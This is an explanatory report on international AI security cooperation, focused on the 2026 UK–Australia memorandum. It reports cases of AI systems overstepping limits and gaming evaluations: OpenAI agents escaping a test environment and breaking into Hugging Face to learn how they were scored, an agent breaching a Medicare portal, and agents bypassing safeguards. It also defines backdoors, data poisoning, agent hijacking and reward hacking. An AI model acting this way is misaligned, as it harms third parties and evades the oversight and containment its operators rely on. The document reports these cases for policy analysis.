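# International cooperation on AI security, including the UK–Australia pact

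## What AI security means and which public bodies work on it

On 25 May 2026, the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, and Australia's Assistant Minister for Science, Technology and the Digital Economy, Andrew Charlton, signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety and security in Canberra. In a UK government press release that morning, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, ministers presented it as a partnership between two public institutes, one in each country, that study the risks of the most advanced AI systems. Such a memorandum normally states the intentions of governments or their agencies without creating legal obligations.

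AI security means protection against serious harm from AI systems. The harm can come from people who misuse the systems, for instance in cyber-attacks, or from systems that act outside their operators' control.

### Basic terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot, and a general-purpose model can do many jobs, such as translating a contract or correcting computer code, without a separate design for each. Models do not stay at the frontier for long. Britain's AI Security Institute compared the cyber skills of leading models, including two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It found that these two, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten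 months. On those figures, an ability that only a few companies' models have in spring may be available to anyone with suitable hardware by autumn.

An *AI agent* is a model with access to tools and permission to use them. An agent can book a train ticket by opening the website, picking the train and paying, rather than just explaining how to do it as a chatbot would.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. For example, a web page might have a field for a customer number and pass whatever a visitor types there straight to its database. A visitor who types a database command instead of a number may get back every customer's records.

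An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A tester might give a model a copy of a program with a known flaw and count how often, in a hundred attempts, the model finds the flaw and writes code to exploit it. Such tests need access that ordinary users don't have. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American testing body, CAISI, had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The notice also says that developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers use these versions because they learn little about whether a model can write attack code if it refuses to try.

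### Three risks under one name

The most familiar risk is that people use AI to attack others. In late November 2026 a cyber-attack forced services of Britain's work and pensions ministry offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools had enabled it, although investigations were still under way, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham also said there had been more AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Both statements depend on inference, because an intruder's commands don't show whether a person or a model wrote them. Officials also count the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons,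 and to commit fraud, as misuse.

AI systems may also do harm that nobody asked for. An agent told to make a failing software test pass might break into the computer that holds the expected answers, with no human attacker involved. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, raised this kind of risk in a February 2025 letter to a parliamentary committee chair. Citing an international scientific report, Kyle (2025) wrote that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users, and that nobody yet knew its full extent.

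By late 2026 officials were making the point more sharply. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned that AI may gain new abilities faster than people learn to supervise and restrain it unless something changes, though they were "highly uncertain" about this. In the passages The Straits Times printed, their evidence was that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, while current safety techniques have "significant limitations".

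A third group of risks concerns the models as targets. A trained model is in the end a very large file of numbers, and a thief who copies the file can run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. Tampering takes several forms:

- In *data poisoning*, an attacker plants material in the data from which a model learns, so that it picks up behaviour its developer did not intend.
- A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that waits for a trigger. A coding model might write sound code until a certain phrase appears in the request, and then insert a flaw.
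- In *agent hijacking*, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email containing an order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

These risks overlap. A hijacked agent has been tampered with and is also a tool for an attack, and a stolen model is useful mainly to someone who intends to misuse it. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes a single team at the American testing body that works on data poisoning, agent hijacking, jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and reward hacking (a model's earning a high score in a way its designers did not intend). The risks are still worth distinguishing because different people can address them. Police and network defenders can act against a criminal who uses AI, but only the developer can retrain a model that escapes its operators' control, and preventing theft depends first on the developer's own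 physical and digital security.

### Who does what

An AI security institute is a government body that evaluates advanced AI and studies its risks; several countries call theirs an AI safety institute. The British one is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has more than 100 technical staff. It is not a regulator. It has no legal power to make companies hand over models and relies on their goodwill, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). Companies also work voluntarily with its American counterpart, which is part of NIST, the measurement and standards agency within the Department of Commerce. Australia was still setting up its institute when ministers signed the UK–Australia memorandum in Canberra, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial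 intelligence safety and security* (2026). At first, therefore, most of the expertise could only flow from Britain to Australia.

Cyber security agencies defend networks and warn the public. Britain's is the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security. It has told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical national infrastructure, such as power and water, within two years. An institute knows what a model was able to do in tests, perhaps before its public release, while a cyber agency knows what intruders are doing to real networks. A hospital could not judge how worried to be from either kind of knowledge alone, which is one reason the British government wants its institute to draw on the Centre's expertise.

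Ministries sign the agreements because the institutes are mostly parts of ministries and do not conduct their own foreign relations. The *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) is typical. Its participants are two industry departments, though it covers cooperation between their institutes.

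Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and a few other companies build the models and decide when each one is ready, who may see it beforehand and in what form. These companies are not parties to agreements between governments. They deal with the institutes under separate arrangements, such as those that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made with the American body in May 2026. A government can therefore promise to share its own test results with an ally, but not a model that a company owns.

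### From Bletchley to Seoul

None of these institutes existed before the autumn of 2023. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November that year. The UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed with the European Union on a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. They affirmed in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* that developers of unusually powerful systems bear "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including by testing them. Around the time of the summit, Britain also launched what ministers described to the UK Parliament as the world's first AI Safety Institute.

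A smaller group went further on the second day. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the European Union and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI recognised that it was important for governments and developers to work together on safety testing. China was not in this group.

The same ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union met again at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. They adopted the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), in which they undertook to link their public institutes in an international network. According to the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore had each founded an institute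 since Bletchley, and the European Union had opened an AI Office with a safety unit. Australia endorsed the idea in Seoul but was still building its own institute two years later, so membership has never required equal testing capacity.

### Why two institutes dropped "safety"

On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, Kyle renamed the British body the AI Security Institute. The UK government explained in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the new name better matched a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons development, cyber-attacks and crime. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, which works with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

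The change looks more like a public narrowing of scope than a new line of work, though this is open to argument. Kyle said that the institute's work would stay the same, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. A critic quoted at the time by UKAuthority, a public-sector technology news site, objected that the government had "explicitly cut out" bias and risked leaving a range of harms to people and society unaddressed. Kyle answered part of this objection in the February letter, writing that other programmes in the department dealt with bias. The letter also kept loss of control within the institute's remit, so "security" still covered more than defence against human attackers.

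The American change had a different motive. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining of "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security" (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). Carvao (2025) read the new name as a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. The centre's tasks partly support this reading. Lutnick told it to evaluate the AI systems of America's adversaries, help secure US dominance of international AI standards and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. But the centre also remained responsible for testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, which is close to what the British institute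 does. British and American scientists can therefore compare methods without much difficulty, although their governments may want the results for different purposes.

The American body has since changed its name again, from CAISI to CAISSI. In the autumn of 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects at the US space agency. The tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost word for word those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

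| Country | Earlier name | Name in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute (2023) | AI Security Institute (since February 2025) |
| United States | AI Safety Institute, then CAISI (June 2025) | CAISSI (since autumn 2026) |
| Canada | none | Canadian AI Safety Institute |
| Australia | none | Australian AI Safety Institute |

### Kinds of arrangement

Press offices use "pact", a word with no legal meaning, for almost any agreement between governments, so it covers very different arrangements. The UK–Australia document is a bilateral memorandum, which states what the two governments intend to do together. Intelligence partnerships, such as the Five Eyes of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, are older than any AI institute and share secret material. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) provides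 for using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports. The testing network that began in Seoul, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, brings institutes together to work on methods. In a political declaration, many states announce shared aims, as they did at Bletchley. Burnham hopes that the G20 group of large economies will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law, whatever its title. A standard is a published technical specification, usually written by expert committees, that companies follow voluntarily unless a law or contract requires it.

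## Why AI-related cyber risk is treated as a cross-border problem

The UK government's press release on the Canberra memorandum quoted Narayan on the risks of AI, particularly in cyber security: "No country can tackle that alone." This claim needs justification, because most defence against hackers is local. A hospital in Leeds is safer when its own staff install updates and keep backups, which no foreign government can do for them.

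AI-related cyber risk is usually treated as a cross-border problem on the grounds that attackers can strike from any country, and that countries run the same software, so a single vulnerability exposes all of them. Proponents of this view also argue that a few companies in a few countries build the models, while the harm can occur elsewhere, and that abilities only the best models have soon appear in models anyone can download. The evidence for these claims varies in strength.

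### Attackers can be anywhere

An intruder on a computer network needs only a connection, which can run through machines in several other countries. The victim's police may never identify the intruder, and often could not make an arrest if they did. This was true long before AI, but a shortage of skill limited the number of dangerous attackers. In *AI cyber threats*, an April 2026 open letter to business leaders, the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote that the most serious attacks had for years depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals. They added that AI models were becoming able to do work that used to require rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software.

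Some attacks of this kind have already happened. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites Anthropic's autumn 2025 report of the first large-scale espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. It also says that by mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese attackers had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in one Asian country. The second example is weaker because the attackers' identity is only suspected and their method only reported. Booz Allen is also a consultancy that sells cyber services to the American government, so it has a commercial interest in the threat.

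### The December 2026 test

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute on 1 December 2026, provides better evidence of how much skill a model can supply. It gives the results of three OpenAI models on the institute's hardest *cyber range*, a simulated computer network in which a model has to plan an attack and carry it through many steps, recovering when something fails.

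The range, Zero Energy, imitates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The work took five months. In earlier ranges, the builders deliberately left a weak route for models to find, but they left none in Zero Energy, so a model had to find its own.

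| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The time of about five hours and the cost of $50 reported in headlines come from GPT-6.2 Astra's single fastest run. Some newspapers compared those five hours with the five months people had needed to build the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that this compares the time taken to pass a test with the time taken to build one.

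The institute was more struck by how the models got in. They formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

At the median price, a hundred attempts would cost roughly $17,000 in model usage. A small criminal group in almost any country could afford that, but it could not buy what the institute tested. Four conditions limit what anyone can infer from the result:

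- *Safeguards were off.* The institute ran the models without the protections that OpenAI applies in public use. OpenAI said it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for higher-risk requests and extra vetting for people who want broader access.
- *Nobody was on guard.* The network had automated security controls but no staff who watched for intruders and responded.
- *The models had a head start.* A configuration error gave them more access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an intruder with a foothold would be.
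- *The network was small.* Most corporate networks are larger and include cloud services and real users. A smaller network offers fewer ways in, but there is also less to search.

The lack of guards may matter a good deal. Irregular, a company that evaluates models for security risks, tested GPT-6 Astra separately. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model succeeded in every simulated network attack in one set of short tasks, but in only 52 percent of the tasks on evasion, or staying undetected, compared with 51 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. That finding is hard to reconcile with the model's eleven wins out of eleven on Zero Energy. The head start may explain some of the difference, and a network can follow many recommended practices without being fully hardened.

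The test is good evidence that a model with a foothold in a fairly well-built, unattended network can take it over without human help. It is weaker evidence that a model can break in from outside, and no evidence that one can outwit a competent security team. The institute called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models can probably do more than the test showed.

The institute also judged that the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", its top tier for cyber security. OpenAI gives two ways for a model to reach that tier. One is to find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working attack code for them without human intervention. The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. The Zero Energy result is relevant to the second.

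The pace of progress is perhaps more worrying than any single score. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. By mid-November two models had solved a range that the institute had expected to remain unsolved for much longer. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus" for all of them. The Five Eyes countries had issued a joint warning in June.

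### Countries run the same software

Ministries in London, Canberra and Nairobi use many of the same operating systems, browsers and network devices. A vulnerability in one of these shared products exists in all three places, and an *exploit*, the code that takes advantage of it, needs little or no change to work abroad. Exposure still varies, because one country may install the fix in days and another in months.

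*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a rush of disclosures of critical flaws in autumn 2026. One of them affected GitLab, a platform where programming teams around the world keep their code. Security staff everywhere had to deal with the same announcements in the same weeks, and Lambert expects the rise in known vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

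Damage can also pass from one country's systems to another's. In June 2017 attackers hid a destructive program, later called NotPetya, in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread from offices in Ukraine through the internal networks of multinational companies, including the Danish shipping firm Maersk, which put its losses at up to $300 million. NotPetya exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier. It also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to log in to neighbouring ones, so it could spread from a computer without the fix to computers that had it. Britain and the United States later blamed the Russian military for the attack.

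### A few makers, and victims elsewhere

Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) described AI as a technology dominated by the United States and China, and reported that Britain wanted to work with countries such as France, Germany and Canada in response. The cyber tests fit that description. All three models on Zero Energy came from one American company, and the strongest open-weight models in recent comparisons come mostly from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Other governments can regulate what companies sell on their territory, but they have much less say over how a laboratory in California or Beijing trains and tests a model before selling it. This matters more now because risks emerge earlier, during development, according to the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

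In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers around the world share AI models. According to Booz Allen, the agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities, got out of their test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the test. No state ordered the attack, and no criminal gang profited from it. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

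The usual tools of international security don't suit such a case well. Governments deter hostile states with the threat of sanctions or retaliation, and criminals with the threat of prison, but neither threat does much to deter an agent acting to raise its test score. The developer could have prevented the break-in with better containment. Other governments have an interest in making sure the developer does so and in hearing quickly when containment fails, as Australia found after an OpenAI agent breached its Medicare data portal in June. OpenAI has said that Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so other models were already capable of this sort of harm.

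The incident quickly raised concern among British politicians, and a committee asked the government, in a letter published by the UK Parliament, what the break-in implied for Britain's own safety framework and whether the rules on reporting such incidents were adequate. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) noted that agents had broken out of test environments, entered government systems and bypassed safeguards. It listed the lack of any statutory power to obtain access to models among the gaps in British law. Even with such a power, Britain would find it hard to enforce a demand on a company with no staff or property in the country.

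On 29 November 2026, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Burnham a warning about loss of control, which concerns the same danger. They wrote about two weeks after the institute's staff had finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra. Their forecast is uncertain by their own account, which makes it a weak basis for policy. If they are right, though, no single government outside the United States and China could do much about it, because the leading AI companies are mostly in those two countries.

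### How quickly abilities spread

The best measure of how fast AI abilities spread is how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. In July, the AI Security Institute estimated this lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks, and other researchers have reached similar figures. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index kept by the research group Epoch AI and found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored where the frontier had been six to seven months earlier. The lag may be shorter for general ability. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. The three estimates used different tests, so they only suggest that the lag differs between cyber and general ability.

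The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared a Chinese model, whose weights Moonshot AI published in November, with an Anthropic model from June. The Chinese model did about as well on three new cyber ranges, which suggests a lag of roughly five months. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range. The institute concluded that the gap had broadly held, while the cyber skill of openly available models had risen. The British and American institutes had already jointly assessed an earlier Kimi model in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

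Open weights also affect how to interpret the Zero Energy result. Anyone who has downloaded a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Testing with the safeguards off does not reflect how the public uses GPT-6.2 Astra, but it is quite realistic for an open-weight model of equal skill. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. If the gap stays at four to seven months, such an open-weight model would appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027. This extrapolation could easily fail, for example if a Chinese company kept its best weights private or progress on cyber tasks slowed.

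A national ban would do little about any of this, because it would bind only people who obey that country's law. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that openly distributed models "make it impossible to be an isolated island". But open distribution also helps defenders. A small country with no AI industry can download the same model, run it on its own computers and look for flaws in its own systems before someone else does.

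### A worked example of shared exposure

None of this yet proves that countries gain by cooperating, since each might do best by looking after itself. In *Interdependent Security* (2003), Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal built a simple model of when that is so. In one of their examples, an airline that screens every bag it checks in can still lose an aircraft to a bag transferred from an airline that screens nothing. Its own spending then buys less safety, so it may decide not to spend at all.

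The same reasoning works for two countries with linked networks. Suppose that:

- a successful attack costs a country L = 100;
- an undefended country has a probability p = 0.2 of suffering a direct attack;
- an undefended partner passes an attack on with probability q = 0.2;
- defence costs c = 18.

Defence stops every direct attack but none that arrive through the partner, and a country can suffer the loss only once. The numbers are illustrative.

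If both countries defend themselves, each pays 18 and has no other losses. If neither does, each has a 20 percent chance of losing 100 to a direct attack, an expected loss of 20. In the other 80 percent of cases, an attack may still come through the partner, which adds 0.8 × 0.2 × 100 = 16 and brings the total to 36. A country that defends itself alone pays 18 and still expects to lose 0.2 × 100 = 20 through its partner, for a total of 38. An undefended country with a defended partner faces only the direct risk, an expected loss of 20.

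| Cost to one country | Partner defends | Partner does not defend |
|---|---|---|
| It defends | 18 | 38 |
| It does not defend | 20 | 36 |

The columns show that defending is cheaper for a country if its partner defends (18 against 20), but going without is cheaper if its partner doesn't (36 against 38). The situation is therefore stable whether both countries defend or neither does, because neither can save money by changing course alone. Two rational governments can get stuck in the outcome where neither defends, even though it costs each of them twice as much.

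There are two stable outcomes whenever the cost of defence is between pL(1 − q) and pL, which in this example means between 16 and 20. A country defends itself whatever its partner does if the cost is below 16, and never defends itself if the cost is above 20.

Each country will defend if it is confident enough that the other will too. Let r be the probability that a government assigns to its partner's defending. Its expected cost is 18r + 38(1 − r) if it defends and 20r + 36(1 − r) if it does not, so defending costs less when r exceeds one half. A government that thinks its partner is 40 percent likely to defend will hold back, but it will go ahead if good information raises the figure to 60 percent. It needs no threat of punishment, because once each side expects the other to defend, keeping the promise costs less than breaking it. This is the best theoretical case for a memorandum without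 legal force, provided that the two sides can see enough of each other's work to believe each other's assurances.

A small group of countries can sometimes lead others to defend themselves, which Kunreuther and Heal call tipping. In an example with five countries, each linked to the other four, defence now costs 15 instead of 18. A country saves 20 by defending itself if all its partners are defended, and this saving falls by a fifth for each partner that isn't. With four undefended partners, the saving is about 8, so no country starts. But if three countries commit to defending themselves, each of the other two has only one undefended partner and would save 16, which is more than the cost of 15. This result depends on the numbers chosen. At the original cost of 18, a country would need all four partners to defend themselves first.

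Assurance fails when a country gains by breaking its word. Suppose a country that skips the defence gets its AI products to market sooner than a partner that defends, and that this lead is worth 5. If the partner defends, skipping the defence now brings a net loss of 20 − 5 = 15, compared with 18 for defending. If the partner also skips it, the loss is 36, compared with 38 for defending. Each country therefore does better by skipping the defence whatever the other does, and both lose 36 when they would have lost only 18 by keeping their word. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance about the partner's intentions cannot solve it, because a government that is certain its partner will defend has even more reason to cheat. A penalty above 3 would solve it if the partner could reliably detect the breach.

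Real relations between governments can resemble either case. Britain and Australia seem close to the first, since neither is racing the other to build frontier models and both mainly want their networks to work. Britain has also looked to other middle powers, and Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues from earlier cyber crises that such countries are stronger together. The United States and China look more like the second. Booz Allen urges Washington to "create and sustain cyber overmatch", which means winning a race. Nobody has measured p or q for a real pair of countries, so the model can show what an agreement would have to achieve but not whether a particular one is worth signing.

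### Objections

Sceptics can reply that most protection is still domestic patching, and most of the money and effort should indeed go there. Installing Microsoft's fix in 2017 and separating networks properly protected an organisation from NotPetya much more than signing a declaration would have. In the worked example, a country no longer needs any assurance once q falls below 0.1, meaning that attacks rarely spread from a partner, because defending alone then becomes worth 18.

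For companies that share networks and suppliers, though, NotPetya suggests that the risk of spread isn't small. A British hospital also typically waits for a foreign manufacturer to write a patch, and the first warning that a new model can exploit a certain kind of flaw may come from a laboratory or institute abroad. Such cooperation makes domestic work faster and better targeted, but can't replace it.

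Another objection is that AI adds nothing new, because all cybercrime crosses borders. Ransomware gangs were extorting money from foreign hospitals well before AI models could write exploits, and police forces already had ways to cooperate against them. It is also unclear how much extra harm AI has done so far. Lambert thought the overstretched emergency teams in October looked like "the system working", and cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from a large theft from a cryptocurrency exchange that month, because that industry has a long history of hacks.

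However, AI weakens the limit that scarce skill used to set on serious attacks, as Kendall and Jarvis argued. It can also cause a break-in that no person intended, as at Hugging Face. Police treaties are of little help in such cases because there may be no criminal to extradite. Perhaps the most useful change for governments is that they can get advance warning of what attackers may soon be able to do, because frontier models can be tested before release. Defenders then have some months before open-weight models offer the same skill without safeguards, but only countries that learn the test results can use that time to prepare.

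The worry about sharing vulnerabilities is harder to answer, because information that helps a defender find a hole also helps an attacker. AI has made this worse. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) examined the time between Firefox's developers publishing a security fix in the browser's code and users receiving the update. Although the developers had published only the fixes, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

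Governments that exchange details of unrepaired flaws risk a leak, and the risk grows with the size of the group. If each recipient has an independent 2 percent chance of leaking a secret, the chance of a leak is almost 10 percent with five recipients and 45 percent with thirty. It therefore makes sense to share flaws with the manufacturer first, and with few others until a fix has reached users. Governments can circulate other findings more freely. For example, reporting that a certain model can now take over a simulated office network helps defenders judge how urgently to act without giving attackers a specific way in.

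Finally, a state may prefer to keep a vulnerability secret for its own spies or soldiers to use, and there is no complete answer to this objection. The standard example is the Windows flaw exploited by NotPetya. According to American press reports, the National Security Agency used the flaw for years and told Microsoft about it after losing control of the tool it had built to exploit it. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, and a month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool. In May, WannaCry used the same flaw to lock computers in about 150 countries, including many in hospitals in Britain, one of America's closest allies.

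In the terms of the worked example, a state that keeps a software flaw secret gains by leaving its partners undefended, which pushes even friendly states towards the prisoner's dilemma. AI may reduce that gain, because if many people can run models that search the same software, someone else is likely to find the flaw sooner. That gives governments a reason to have more flaws repaired, though an agency that expects to use a flaw soon may well prefer to keep it secret.

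## What the UK–Australia memorandum says

Narayan and Charlton signed the memorandum in Canberra on 25 May 2026. It leaves most of the practical work to the UK AI Security Institute and the Australian AI Safety Institute.

Both governments say the institutes' main tasks under the memorandum are to share information on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, conduct joint research and develop best practice for testing AI systems. *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*, a release from Charlton and Tim Ayres, Australia's minister for industry and science, says the research will include new ways to measure and manage risks. Neither government's announcement gave a budget, a number of joint tests or a deadline.

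### Two accounts of one document

The British account focuses on cyber-attacks. The UK government said the institutes would track how attackers could use frontier systems and how the same systems could strengthen defences. It cited new research by its own institute on the growing cyber skills of AI models as the reason for urgency.

Australia published an overview, the ministers' release and a news item from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, none of which mentions cyber-attacks. The overview and the release use the phrase "safety and security", while the British headline uses only "security".

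The accounts also differ on two smaller points. Only the British release mentions staff exchanges, and only as something the partnership will "open the door" to. The Australian accounts list support for the International Network as an aim of the memorandum, while the British release describes the network as something the institute already works through.

Much of this difference is probably due to the audiences each government was addressing. Britain had taken "safety" out of its institute's name the year before, while Australia was presenting the deal as part of a national plan to keep Australians safe from AI in general. The difference had narrowed by July. In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech in Sydney that month, Charlton listed the British institute's priorities, beginning with cyber misuse, and described them as global challenges that middle powers should tackle together, partly through this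 partnership.

Neither government appears to have published the full text, which would settle such questions. Australia's page is an overview a few paragraphs long. The UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with the Australian AI Safety Institute* describes an agreement "between Institutes", while the Australian Government describes one between the two countries, so even the formal participants are unclear.

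### The memorandum with Canada as a guide

The closest published counterpart is Australia's memorandum with Canada. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources dates its online copy 5 March 2026, although Charlton later said that Australia had signed with both Canada and the UK in May. The UK memorandum may differ from the Canadian one on any point.

Some signs suggest that the British and Canadian memorandums share a template. In their release on the British deal, Ayres and Charlton wrote of the "responsible development, deployment, governance and use of safe and trustworthy AI", and the same phrase appears in the first paragraph of the Canadian text. The department also called the British deal a "framework for technical cooperation", the phrase the Canadian memorandum uses to define its purpose. This evidence is modest, because one department wrote or published all of these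 documents and may simply reuse its usual phrases.

In clause 2 of the Canadian text, the two industry departments list what their cooperation "may include":

- exchanging information on AI technologies, risks, methods, tools and evaluations;
- coordinating work on internationally recognised guidelines and standards for evaluating AI;
- joint research on how to measure AI systems and how to reduce the risks of advanced ones;
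- joint studies of *synthetic content*, meaning text, pictures or sound that AI has made or heavily altered, such as deepfakes;
- exchanges of staff between the institutes and between non-governmental organisations.

The word "may" makes the items on this list optional, and the two sides can agree to add others. Synthetic content appears twice because Australia and Canada had already worked together on it. The list does not mention cyber-attacks. If the British release reflects the wording of the British memorandum, the two texts differ on this point.

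### Getting started

The Canadian text sets only two firm deadlines. Within 30 days of its taking effect, each department names the officials in charge and tells the other in writing who they are (clause 3.1), so a tester in Sydney who gets an alarming result knows whom to write to in Ottawa. Within 180 days, the two sides jointly write a workplan (clause 3.2). The workplan turns the list of permitted activities into projects, which might include both institutes running the same tests on the same model in the spring and comparing their scores. For a single large project, they can add a separate "implementing arrangement" (clause 3.3).

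If the British memorandum has the same deadlines as the Canadian one and took effect on signature, the contact points were due by 24 June 2026 and the workplan by 21 November. Neither government seems to have published a workplan, and the Canadian text would not require them to, because it provides only for writing one.

### What each side may tell the other

In clause 5.1, which matters most for security, the departments state that the memorandum "does not authorise the sharing of classified, sensitive or protected information" that carries a security classification. For example, if Australian testers find that a new model can write working attack code for a common make of office router, they may tell their Canadian colleagues, provided that nobody has classified the finding. But if Australia's signals intelligence agency then learns that a hostile state is already using the model in this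 way, and classifies the report, the memorandum does not authorise passing that report on.

The clause does not forbid officials from sharing such a report by another route, such as the Five Eyes channels in the Cabinet Office's renewed partnership with Canada. But an institute that relied on the memorandum alone could learn what a model can do in a laboratory but not who is using it against real targets. In Sydney, Charlton said that the agreements with Britain and Canada gave Australia's institute "shared intelligence" on the risks of advanced AI, though for Canada, at least, this can only mean unclassified information.

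Under Clause 6, each side is expected to keep confidential whatever the other supplies for the joint work, including anything said by telephone. This does not apply to information that is already public, or that the recipient already had, got freely from somebody else, or worked out for itself. If the UK tells Australia about a trick that defeats a model's safeguards, and an Australian tester later finds the same trick independently, Australia may publish it. Australia would need evidence, such as dated test logs, that the tester had not relied on the British tip.

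The memorandum gives confidential material limited protection. A department that intends to pass such material to a third party "will seek to provide reasonable notice" to the department that supplied it, and will tell the third party that the material is confidential. On a plain reading, the supplier cannot veto the disclosure. National law also takes priority over the memorandum, so a court order could force disclosure. Clause 5.3 allows separate terms, which an institute would do well to agree on before sharing a particularly sensitive finding.

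Three further clauses deal with predictable sources of friction:

- *Intellectual property* (clause 4). If the two institutes write a set of tests together and a company wants to license it, they need a separate contract to settle who owns it.
- *Personal information* (clause 7). The departments do not intend to share information about identifiable people. Records of real users' conversations with a chatbot would need the names removed, or possibly a separate written agreement.
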